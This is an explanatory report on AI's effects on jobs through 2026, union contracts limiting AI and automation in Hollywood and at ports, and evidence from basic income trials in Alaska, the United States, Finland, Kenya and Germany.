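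Advertised pay did not fall, which is consistent with the payroll study. Posts that asked applicants to use AI tools barely declined, while all other posts declined by 5.2 per cent. But posts asking for AI use were only about 2 per cent of the total, too few to offset the decline in the rest.

The method has several weaknesses. Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of employment, because firms can advertise posts they never fill or hire without advertising, and AI has made advertisements easier to write. The companies in the sample posted only 18 per cent of all online advertisements, and the sample excludes small firms without listed shares. OpenRouter's customers may also use agents differently from other users.

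The score is noisy because it comes from about 26 weekly observations and share prices move for many reasons. It alone explains less than 1 per cent of the variation between companies in how their advertisements changed after the release. A small average effect can still be real, and the result held when the economists changed the length of the window. But the comparison before and after Claude Code 2.0 is valid only if nothing else affected the same companies at the same time.

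Claude Code is a tool for writing software, but the estimated effect of its release was close to zero in high technology and telecommunications and largest in health care, which includes hospitals and drug companies. These differences also make it harder to attribute the decline to the release, although agents do much more than write software and the estimates for single industries are imprecise.

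The two studies also differ on the usefulness of occupational exposure scores. The payroll study relies on them, although its result holds with several different scores. Borri and colleagues found that the average score for a company's occupations, including the score based on GPT-4, did not reliably predict changes in its job advertisements. Both results could be right if the scores, which date from when AI mostly meant chatbots, are a poor measure of exposure to agents.

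### Studies that find little effect

Some researchers have looked directly at people who use AI and found almost no effect on their pay or hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to government records. Users said chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their working time, but their earnings and recorded hours changed no differently from those of similar people who did not use chatbots.

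This is strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots because it is based on what people did rather than what AI could do in theory. But firms and workers choose whether to adopt AI, so users and non-users may differ in ways the records don't capture. AI can also affect people at firms that don't use it, and the surveys ended before agents became common.

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution compared how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed when office computers and the internet arrived. The mix was changing only slightly faster than it had then, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this and two other American studies from 2025 as agreeing with their own finding that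 jobs exposed to AI have not declined overall.

The shortfall among young workers would barely show in national figures even if AI had caused all of it, because ordinary changes in the economy can easily hide a loss that small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the payroll sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two more exposed groups in November 2022, so these exposed young workers were less than 6 per cent of the sample. If the shortfall equals 21 per cent of their starting number, the loss is at most 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample over three and a half years. Some of these workers found other work, which makes the net loss smaller still.

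### What counts of AI layoffs measure

Newspapers often report a different number, the layoffs that employers themselves blame on AI. The usual source is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the cuts that employers announce. According to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, American employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up from 43,994 in October. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the number that employers linked to AI:

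| Period | Cuts linked to AI |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | 1,265 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 |
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 |
| Since 2023 | 214,218 |

As Human Resources Director points out, Challenger records the reasons employers give for job cuts without verifying them, and some announced cuts never lead to job losses.

Some companies may blame AI for job cuts that had other causes, because investors may prefer to hear that a firm is becoming more efficient than that its sales are falling. Others may describe cuts caused by AI as restructuring because they fear bad publicity. Many cuts also have several causes, so a single stated reason can't show how many jobs would have survived without AI.

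The jump from 1,265 to 20,992 in one month also shows how much the count depends on a few announcements. In November, the Ohio consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030 and named AI among its reasons. Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably accounts for much of the month's total. Some of those jobs may go as people retire, and the company could change its plans.

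Even if every employer's explanation were accurate, the 142,393 cuts so far this year would be less than 0.1 per cent of American jobs. Announced cuts of all kinds were 41 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025, partly because government agencies cut far fewer jobs. But the count leaves out jobs that firms decided not to advertise or fill, and the payroll data suggest that most of the change has been in those jobs.

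The count may still be a useful record of what managers intend. Earlier in the year, most announcements citing AI came from technology firms, but in November insurers and consumer goods companies made them too. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, the most on record for the industry, and Allstate gave AI as one of its reasons.

### The American labour market in November 2026

Few people are losing their jobs. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that 181,000 people filed first-time claims for unemployment benefits in the latest week with data, the fewest since 1969. This fits the payroll study's finding that employers are dismissing fewer people, but the figure mostly leaves out new graduates, who usually haven't worked long enough to claim.

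Hiring is much weaker. Employers have announced plans to take on 678,188 people this year, 36 per cent more than in 2025, but about 72 per cent of those jobs are seasonal. The number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), though economists had expected employers to add 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 per cent, but it counts only people who are looking for work.

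## How workers have resisted automation since 2023

Most organised campaigns against automation since 2023 have tried to control how employers use machines, as the framework knitters did in 1811. Unlike the knitters, today's workers can legally join a union and strike. Hollywood's writers and actors and dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won contract limits on AI or robots by striking. Drivers were less able to shut down their industry, so they turned to lawmakers and won much less.

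### Writers and actors in Hollywood

ChatGPT came out a few months before the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, had to negotiate a new contract. Writers feared that studios would have a chatbot draft a script and then pay a person a smaller fee to fix it. John Rogers, who co-chairs the guild's AI committee, told its magazine, Written By, that studios at first refused to discuss AI protections. The writers went on strike in May 2023 for 148 days. The actors joined them in July, and the two strikes together halted most American film and television production.

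The contract that ended the writers' strike removes much of the reason to use AI in place of a writer, without banning it, as the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. A studio that hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay must pay and credit that person as the first writer, so it saves nothing on the fee. AI material "can't be used to undermine a writer's credit or separated rights", according to the contract as quoted by Fortune (2023). Separated rights are extra rights that original writers keep in their work. Studios must also tell writers when material comes from AI, and they can't force anyone to use AI.

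The guild met every major studio to discuss AI, and Written By reported in 2025 that the guild had seen no evidence of studios using AI to generate scripts. The guild had strong reason to look for violations, but a studio breaking the rules would have been unlikely to admit it. The AI clauses also protect only writers who get hired. The guild says a contraction in the industry has cut the number of writing jobs, and the clauses do not require studios to make as many programmes as before.

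The 2023 contract left open whether studios could use scripts to train AI. The 2026 contract, which writers approved in April, requires companies to notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but payment is not guaranteed. The writers also agreed to a four-year term instead of the usual three, in exchange for more money for their health fund, according to the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Their AI terms therefore run until May 2030, which is a long time when the technology is changing so quickly.

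Studios can replace actors with a digital replica, which copies a real performer's face or voice, or with a "synthetic", an invented person who exists only as AI output. The best-known synthetic is Tilly Norwood. The 2023 contract with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, required producers to get consent for many uses of replicas, and to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic.

Before the 2026 contract talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that producers who used a synthetic performer pay a fund what a human actor would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that this "Tilly Tax" was a nonstarter (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*). The two sides instead agreed on a statement that producers do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a role a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA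 Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) shows that the synthetic performer must also be better than a replica of a real actor. A producer therefore can't justify using one just because a stunt is too dangerous for a person, since a replica could do the stunt and the actor would still be paid.

The contract does not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator will have to decide what it means. Damages can exceed the fee a human actor would have received. If they were capped at that fee, a producer who lost would pay no more than an actor would have cost and might as well take the chance. The union expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, long enough to disrupt a shooting schedule.

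Another clause protects the union's ability to strike. Producers may not use an actor's replica during a strike if the actor could have refused the work and the use requires consent. Without this clause, a studio could keep filming with replicas of striking actors. Members approved the deal in June 2026 with over 90 per cent in favour, though Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that turnout was about 19 per cent.

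Both unions' rules on AI training cover licences that studios sell to outside companies for publicly available systems, so a studio that trained a private system on its own films would not have to give notice. The directors' union took a different approach and also won an employer-funded programme to help directors adapt to AI, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by the employers' law firm Jackson Lewis.

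A case at the news organisation Politico shows that contract clauses on AI can be valuable but slow to enforce. Its journalists' contract required notice, bargaining and human oversight before management introduced AI tools. But Politico published live AI summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and a vice-presidential debate, and launched an AI report-writer for subscribers. *Politico/E&E News journalists win AI arbitration case* (Roush, 2025) reports that an arbitrator found Politico had broken the contract. The journalists announced the ruling more than a year after the convention.

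### Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts

The dockworkers' dispute was mainly about cranes. In a traditional container yard, each crane has at least one operator. A semi-automated crane does part of each movement by itself, and a worker watching a video feed lifts and places the containers, so one person can handle several cranes. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which bargains for about 45,000 dockworkers from Maine to Texas, also wanted protection from driverless trucks and automated gates.

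The International Longshoremen's Association's 2018 contract already included a strong clause, quoted by Fortune (2024), which allowed "no implementation of semi-automated equipment or technology/automation until both parties agree" on staffing and job protection. Employers had still installed semi-automated cranes in New Jersey and Virginia. According to gCaptain, critics said the union's president, Harold Daggett, was trying to stop machines that he and his technology committee had approved.

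The dockworkers walked out for three days in October 2024, their first strike along the whole coast since 1977. A long strike would have cut off much of the country's trade, but President Joe Biden declined to use the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that lets presidents seek to suspend strikes. The union went back to work after the employers offered a large pay rise, with the dispute over automation unresolved. Donald Trump, by then president-elect, backed the union's stand on automation, and the two sides reached a deal in January 2025.

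Dockworkers' top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63 over six years, an increase of 62 per cent, while most of Hollywood writers' minimum rates will rise by about 11 per cent over four years. The dock contract bans fully automated equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", until September 2030. If the two sides cannot agree on other new technology, an arbitrator decides. Employers must also add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

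The added jobs may not replace those lost. Suppose three ordinary cranes each need one operator per shift. Running them for three shifts a day takes nine people. If one person can run all three semi-automated cranes, three operators can cover the day. The contract adds three more jobs, for a total of six. In New Jersey the added jobs are in maintenance, so a displaced operator might also need to learn a new trade.

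The union also won back full "container royalties", which its employers have paid since 1960 to compensate for work lost to containers. Pacific coast employers paid into a fund for the same purpose under their agreement of that year. The new contract stops the union's employers from keeping half of the royalties due on cargo above a set tonnage. Nearly 99 per cent of voting members approved the deal.

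The ban covers only full automation, so employers can keep buying semi-automated cranes. At the time of the deal, the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 to its 116. In September 2025 the union sued the port authority and its chief executive. WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025) quotes the union's claim that Virginia had resisted the new technology rules more than any other port on the two coasts. The union said its members had found new cranes going up that April. A federal judge dismissed the case on mainly technical grounds and left the union free to sue again, according to FreightWaves' *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*.

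Evidence from ports that automated more is disputed. The ILA claimed in 2023 that automation in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated about 600 dock jobs. Maersk, whose terminal the union had singled out, disagreed, and employers' figures showed the number of longshore workers rising from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022. Both figures could be right if the ports were handling more cargo.

### Drivers and the human-on-board laws

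American lorry drivers have much less bargaining power. Many are self-employed or work for firms without a union, so if one group strikes, plenty of others can still move the goods. The Teamsters, the main drivers' union, therefore asked lawmakers to require a trained person in every heavy driverless lorry. This rule would come close to a ban in economic terms, because much of the expected saving from driverless lorries is the driver's pay.

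California's legislature passed a bill of this kind by large majorities in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying state regulators already had enough authority over the vehicles. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In Texas, a 2017 law stops cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles, and the company Aurora began running lorries there with no one on board in May 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the lorry manufacturer's request.

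Taxi drivers have had some success in delaying robotaxis. In Boston in 2025, the Teamsters supported city councillors who proposed requiring a human safety operator in driverless cars. When New York City allowed the robotaxi company Waymo to begin testing that August, a specialist had to sit behind the wheel. In India, the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. It is harder to separate safety from job protection in the American cases.

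Ordinary employment law protects some workers. In late 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man whose company had replaced his map-data work with AI and dismissed him. An arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an outside event that made his contract impossible to carry out. A ruling like this makes dismissals more expensive but doesn't help applicants whom the company never hires.

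### Attacks on driverless cars

People have also damaged or disabled driverless cars, but rarely to save jobs. In San Francisco in 2023, activists calling themselves Safe Street Rebel stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the bonnets. Like the knitters of Arnold who took the jack-wires out of stocking frames, they disabled the machines without destroying them. Their main complaints were about safety, surveillance and the space that cars take from public transport.

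In February 2024 a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car and set it on fire. The crowd made no demands. In June 2025 people burned several more Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Anger about jobs may have played some part in either attack, but there is no good evidence that it was the main motive.

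### What the public fears

The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 64 per cent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

People worry less about their own jobs. In another Pew survey, published in February 2025, about a third of workers expected AI to reduce their job opportunities in the long run. Most Americans also feared that government would not go far enough in regulating AI. But that question covered privacy, false information and many other issues, so the answers do not show that most people would pay higher prices to protect someone else's job.

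### The new Luddites and their critics

The journalist Brian Merchant reclaims the Luddite name in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), arguing that the Luddites objected to the way owners used machines to cheapen their work. He compares the mill owners with companies such as Uber and Amazon. When the screenwriters settled, he wrote that humans had won the first workplace battle with AI. Gavin Mueller goes further in *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), defending slowing technology as a way for workers to gain power.

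Binfield criticizes people who use "Luddite" to mean an enemy of all technology. This criticism applies less to Merchant, who describes the Luddites as fighting over pay and control. That description fits the dockworkers and screenwriters well, but it fits the people who burned Waymo cars much less well, although they came closer to the machine-breaking the Luddites are famous for.

Many economists answer that blocking machines makes most people poorer. Frey blames slow growth before the industrial revolution partly on rulers who blocked machines that would have displaced workers. The economist Alex Tabarrok has pointed out that if higher productivity destroyed jobs overall, two centuries of productivity growth would have left everyone out of work. His argument is a good reply to people who expect every machine to cause lasting unemployment, but not to the workers whom a particular machine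 displaces.

The cost of protecting one trade is easy to overlook. If a rule kept 1,000 unnecessary jobs at $150,000 each, it would cost $150 million a year, or less than 50 cents for each American, but the 1,000 workers would fight hard to keep the rule. If every industry had such rules, everyone would pay for all of them, and most workers could pay more than they gained from their own protection.

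The public loses little from a delay if automation mainly replaces wages with spending on equipment. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated container ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Harold Daggett's son Dennis, another leader of the dockworkers' union, makes a similar point in the ILA's *Longshoremen Newsletter* (2026), where he objects to comparing ports that only move containers from ship to ship with those that must also handle thousands of lorries and trains. The distinction is fair, though his union has an obvious interest in the answer.

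Economists who favour automation often propose compensating the people who lose by it. Daggett rejects universal basic income because he thinks people want "dignity, purpose, and the ability to provide for their families". He also asks who will buy the goods if millions of people can no longer earn a living wage. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution asked much the same question in 1964 and took it as a reason to guarantee everyone an income. Such payments could keep people spending, but they would not meet Daggett's objection about purpose.

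## Alaska's yearly dividend and the trials of regular cash payments

Alaska has paid almost all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Researchers have also tested larger payments in three-year trials in the United States and Germany, a two-year trial in Finland and a trial in Kenya designed to last twelve years. Some recipients worked less, most clearly in the United States, but large numbers did not stop working in any of these places, contrary to what critics of universal payments often expect.

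### Where Alaska's dividend comes from

Oil from Alaska's North Slope suddenly made the state rich in the 1970s. Legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). Voters then created the Alaska Permanent Fund, a public wealth fund that receives at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and invests them in shares, bonds, property and other assets. The year's oil revenue equalled 12.2 per cent of the fund's value in 1982 but only 0.6 per cent in 2016, so the dividend now depends far more on financial markets than on the year's oil sales.

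The state constitution stops legislators from spending the fund's principal. The earnings go into a separate account, which legislators can spend by an ordinary vote. Everyone who has lived in Alaska for a year, including children, can claim an equal share of the dividend, apart from a few groups such as people imprisoned for a serious crime in the previous year. The payment usually arrives in October. It was as low as $331 in 1984 and reached $2,072 in 2015.

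For more than thirty years, a formula set the size of the dividend. The state took roughly half of the fund's average yearly income over the previous five years and divided it among the people who qualified. For example, if the fund had earned an average of $4 billion a year, 600,000 people would have shared about $2 billion, or around $3,300 each.

### The fight over the fund's earnings

Alaska repealed its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, so oil revenue paid for most of its government. When oil prices collapsed in 2014, the fund's earnings became the obvious replacement. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto a year later, ruling that legislators had to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. Since 2018 a law has let the state draw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year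 to cover both public services and dividends. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor that year after promising to restore the full dividend, but legislators have usually paid much less than the old formula would give.

Alaska set its 2026 dividend at $1,000 and added $200 to help with energy costs, for nearly 600,000 people (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). In *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, White (2026) reports a financial adviser's suggestion to spend a third, save a third and splurge with the rest.

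The fund itself is thriving. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts its value at $91.9 billion and the $3.8 billion transfer at about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, which legislators can spend as they choose. The following year's transfer is $4.0 billion, according to Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026). The $1,000 dividends cost a little under $600 million of that, or about 15 per cent, and most of the rest pays for government.

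Legislators have also stopped adding money to the fund's protected principal to keep pace with inflation. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that they moved none of the year's earnings into the principal, for the second year in a row. Unless new royalties make up the difference, inflation will reduce what the principal can buy, and today's budget will leave future Alaskans with less.

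Supporters of a larger dividend argue that cutting it works like a tax on people with low incomes. A $1,000 cut takes 5 per cent of a $20,000 income and half a per cent of a $200,000 income. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, adds that the richest fifth of American households averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income in 2024, and the middle fifth about $1,300. The dividend gives ordinary Alaskans some of the investment income that richer people already have. Legislators who oppose a larger dividend answer that it would mean new taxes or worse schools and roads. Although the dividend was extremely popular and had a formula in ordinary law, it lost most of its share once the state ran short of money.

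### Alaska compared with a synthetic Alaska

Nearly everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, so economists have no group of Alaskans without it to use as a comparison. Jones and Marinescu built a "synthetic" Alaska out of other states. For example, if 64 per cent of Alaska's adults had jobs before the dividend, against 60 per cent in one state and 70 per cent in another, a mixture of 60 per cent of the first state and 40 per cent of the second would match Alaska's rate. If the mixture matches Alaska in other ways too, its later employment rate is a reasonable guess at what Alaska's would have been without the dividend.

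The actual mixture combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. Jones and Marinescu matched it to Alaska on employment, age, sex, education and industry from 1977 to 1981, then followed both until 2014. After 1982, Alaska's employment rate averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than the mixture's. To see how large a gap chance could produce, they repeated the calculation 1,836 times for imaginary dividends with other states and starting years, and about 94 per cent of the repeats produced a bigger gap.

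The share of Alaskans in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, from about 10 per cent, mostly among married women. Some people may have cut their hours, or others may have taken a part-time job when they would otherwise have had none. The part-time result is less certain than the employment result. When Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with the same mixture of states for both outcomes, the rise in part-time work shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant, while employment rose by 3.2 points. When they compared Alaska with Washington alone, the part-time effect was close to zero.

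Studies of lottery winners suggest that payments of this size should reduce employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think Alaskans' spending created enough local jobs to offset this fall. But they calculate that spending added about 1.0 point, which would leave a fall of 0.7. They found that employment fell in industries that sell outside the state but not in those serving local customers, as their explanation predicts, although the synthetic Alaska matched these industries badly.

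The margin of error on employment runs from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. That range includes a fall of 1.7 points, even if local spending did nothing to offset it. The study is therefore good evidence against a collapse in work, but weak evidence that spending cancelled out a small decline. The dividend was also modest, averaging $1,495 a person in 2010 prices, or about $125 a month. A family of four gets four dividends a year for life, which is worth far more than one person's cheque but is not enough to live on.

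### OpenResearch's three-year trial in the United States

The best American evidence on a large payment comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory. Truthout reports that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave more than $24 million to the project, although the laboratory operates independently of both. The results disappointed many supporters of basic income, so it is hard to argue that the funding biased the findings.

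*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, updated January 2026) describes the trial's design and its effects on work. The researchers recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40, with an average household income of about $29,900, around Dallas and Chicago and in nearby smaller towns and rural counties. Most people joined after a letter offered them "$50 or more" a month. Once everyone had enrolled, the researchers drew 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. Because people signed up without knowing that they might get $1,000, the trial probably attracted fewer people with plans for a large sum. About 96 per cent of participants answered the main survey two and a half years into the payments.

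The payments did not shrink when recipients earned more. The organisers also tried to keep recipients from losing other benefits. They excluded anyone in public housing or in a household that received disability benefits. Illinois passed a law that protected food, childcare and other assistance, while Texas offered less protection.

Compared with the group on $50:

- The share of recipients in work fell by 4.1 percentage points.
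- Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week.
- Their own income, leaving out the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year, or 5 per cent.
- Household income, leaving out the payments, fell by about $3,200 a year.

Most of the 1.3-hour fall in average weekly hours came from people who had no job, rather than from everyone working slightly less. If 41 more people in every 1,000 are out of work and each would have worked 35 hours a week, the average falls by 1.4 hours.

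The estimated fall in employment was 2.3 points using surveys alone and 6.6 points using state payroll records alone. The payroll records miss some contract and gig work, and many participants did not supply the number needed to find them there. The researchers prefer the combined estimate of 4.1 points, which is sensible, but the true effect could easily be a couple of points higher or lower.

Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so a $3,200 fall in other household income offset 28 cents of each extra dollar and left the household about $8,200 better off. Partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* that partners were also less likely to win a promotion or move to a better job, while other members of the household were more likely to be in education or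 training. They found no effect on whether households stayed together, the issue that badly damaged the negative income tax in the 1970s.

On average, recipients did not use their freedom to find better jobs, retrain or start businesses, as supporters had hoped. Their jobs were no better than the comparison group's, and the researchers could rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 58 cents. Their periods without a job lasted 8.6 months on average, compared with 7.8 months for the comparison group. They took more interest in starting a business but were not measurably more likely to do it. People in their twenties may have studied a little more, though that result was not statistically significant. Recipients spent most of their extra free time on leisure, and their time spent on childcare hardly changed.

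Leisure has value too, and a parent with two badly paid jobs may need it more than most. But it won't raise their later earnings, as a qualification might.

### What the money bought

*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients spent at least $300 a month more than the comparison group. The largest increases were $67 on food, $52 on rent and $50 on transport, according to Truthout. People forget a lot of their spending when they answer surveys, so the real increase was probably larger. Recipients' savings and other assets rose a little, but so did their debts, and after receiving $36,000 over three years they were hardly any wealthier than the comparison group. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents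 spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

The health results are the most discouraging. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress fell and people had more secure access to food in the first year, but both gains had disappeared by the end of the trial. Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and used hospitals and dentists more. Their physical health did not improve, either by their own account or in blood tests. The average participant was only about 30, so three years may have been too short for better care to have a measurable effect. Even so, experts surveyed by the researchers had predicted larger improvements.

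Recipients' life satisfaction followed the same pattern, rising in the first year and then returning to the comparison group's level. People may have become used to the money. The first year was also during the worst of the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have brought unusual relief.

### Smaller American pilots

Many cities have run their own pilots, and advocates cite them to support a more positive conclusion. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and argues that cash strengthens employment. Part of its evidence is a comparison of how many recipients had full-time jobs before and after the payments. That comparison is misleading for pilots that began during the pandemic, when many people were out of work and would have found jobs anyway. In the OpenResearch trial, wages rose quickly for both groups, and the researchers could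 see the effect of the money only by comparing them.

Randomised pilots choose by chance who receives payments, then compare them with people who don't. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) examined 122 American pilots and found that payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the 30 randomised trials with employment results. But a small pilot provides little evidence on its own. If 100 people receive money, 100 don't, and about 58 per cent of each group would normally have jobs, chance alone will produce a gap of 7 points or more about a third of the time. A real effect of 4 points would therefore be hard to detect.

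A larger trial in Compton, California, gave 695 households about $450 a month for two years. Balakrishnan et al. (2025) found no change in overall labour supply, but the households had $333 a month less in other income than the comparison group. They also spent $302 a month less, excluding major purchases such as cars, apparently because some were paying off debts.

### Finland's trial with unemployed people

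In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 a basic income of €560 a month in place of a minimum unemployment benefit of the same size. They no longer had to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. The government picked them at random from people already on the benefit, and they could not refuse. Everyone else on the benefit served as the comparison group.

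The payment let people keep much more of what they earned from work. Under the old rules, someone who took a job at €2,000 a month lost about 66 per cent of the pay to taxes and withdrawn benefits and kept about €680. With the basic income, they lost 43 per cent and kept about €1,140. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing welfare traps*, found that the number of days people spent in employment did not change significantly in the first year. Most recipients kept using job services, although they no longer had to.

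VATT, the Finnish institute that employed two of the researchers, says no realistic national scheme could improve work incentives this much, because the trial did not raise anyone's taxes to fund the payments. The result counts against the view that benefit rules are what keep unemployed people from working. Some participants probably lacked the skills or health for the jobs available, and extra take-home pay would not have helped them.

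In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group. But the government had tightened the rules for everyone else on the benefit in January 2018, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the basic income. Recipients also reported being more satisfied with life, at 7.3 out of 10 against 6.8 for the comparison group. But only about three in ten recipients and two in ten of the comparison group answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusually content.

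### GiveDirectly's twelve-year payments in Kenya

The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly sends money to people's mobile phones. It began the payments around the start of 2018, and researchers including Abhijit Banerjee and Tavneet Suri divided 295 villages at random into four groups:

| Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|
| 44 | About $0.75 a day for twelve years |
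| 80 | About $0.75 a day for two years |
| 71 | About $500 at once |
| 100 | Nothing |

After two years, adults in the first three groups had received about the same amount of money. Total work had not fallen in any of them, but people had moved from working for wages to working for themselves. Villages that received the one-off payment or were promised twelve years of payments had more small businesses and higher business income. The two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects.

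Since the three groups had received about the same sum by then, timing and expectations must explain the difference. Someone who wants to buy stock for a shop needs a lump sum, which $22 a month doesn't provide. Many people who had been promised twelve years of payments joined savings clubs to raise larger sums. If ten members each put in $20 a month, a different member can take home $200 each month. People who know their payments will continue can commit to a club more safely than people whose payments are about to stop.

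People can react to money they have not yet received, which matters when interpreting the trials. The OpenResearch and German recipients knew their payments would end after three years. The published Kenyan results on work and business cover only the early part of the twelve years, so they don't yet show whether the new businesses lasted.

A separate GiveDirectly programme in the same part of Kenya gave poor households a single payment of about $1,000. In 2025 Edward Miguel and colleagues reported that infant deaths in these households had fallen by nearly half, partly because women could afford to reach a hospital to give birth and could rest before and after.

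### Germany's three-year pilot

In Germany the association Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") raised the money for a pilot from private donors, and researchers at the German Institute for Economic Research in Berlin studied the results. From June 2021 to May 2024, 122 people received €1,200 a month, tax-free, with no conditions. About 1,580 similar people received no payment. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had a net income between €1,100 and €2,600 a month.

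The researchers published their results in April 2025. Recipients, like the comparison group, kept working about 40 hours a week on average. They were more likely to change jobs or take a course, and they saved a substantial part of the money. They also reported better mental health and more satisfaction with their lives.

The German trial was too small to settle whether recipients worked slightly less. If weekly hours typically vary by about ten from person to person, the margin of error with 122 recipients would be nearly two hours either way, so the trial could have missed a fall of 1.3 hours like the American one. It does make a large fall unlikely, at least among people like its participants.

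### Why the results differ

| Trial | Who received money | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, United States | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years, on top of other income | 4.1 points fewer in work, 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years, instead of a benefit | No significant change in the first year |
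| Kenya, long-term group | Adults in 44 villages | $0.75 a day for twelve years | No overall change, more self-employment |
| Germany | 122 people living alone on moderate incomes | €1,200 a month for three years, on top of other income | No measurable change |

Much of the difference between the Finnish and American results comes from what happened to existing benefits. A Finnish recipient who stayed unemployed was no richer than before, but gained more by taking a job. An American recipient was $950 a month better off whether or not they worked, and the reward for an extra hour's work stayed the same. The results are compatible because the trials tested different things. The Finnish trial tested whether a better reward draws people into work, and it hardly did. The American trial tested whether extra income leads people to work less, and it did, slightly.

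Recipients in Kenya were so poor that lack of money kept them from making profitable investments, such as buying stock or a cow, so extra cash could create work. Few Americans in the OpenResearch trial were in that position. Starting a business in Dallas takes far more than $1,000, and most people who might want to start one could not save the payments because they had rent and car bills. The gap in health results has a similar explanation. A few hundred dollars can determine whether a Kenyan mother reaches a hospital, whereas American emergency departments must treat patients before billing them.

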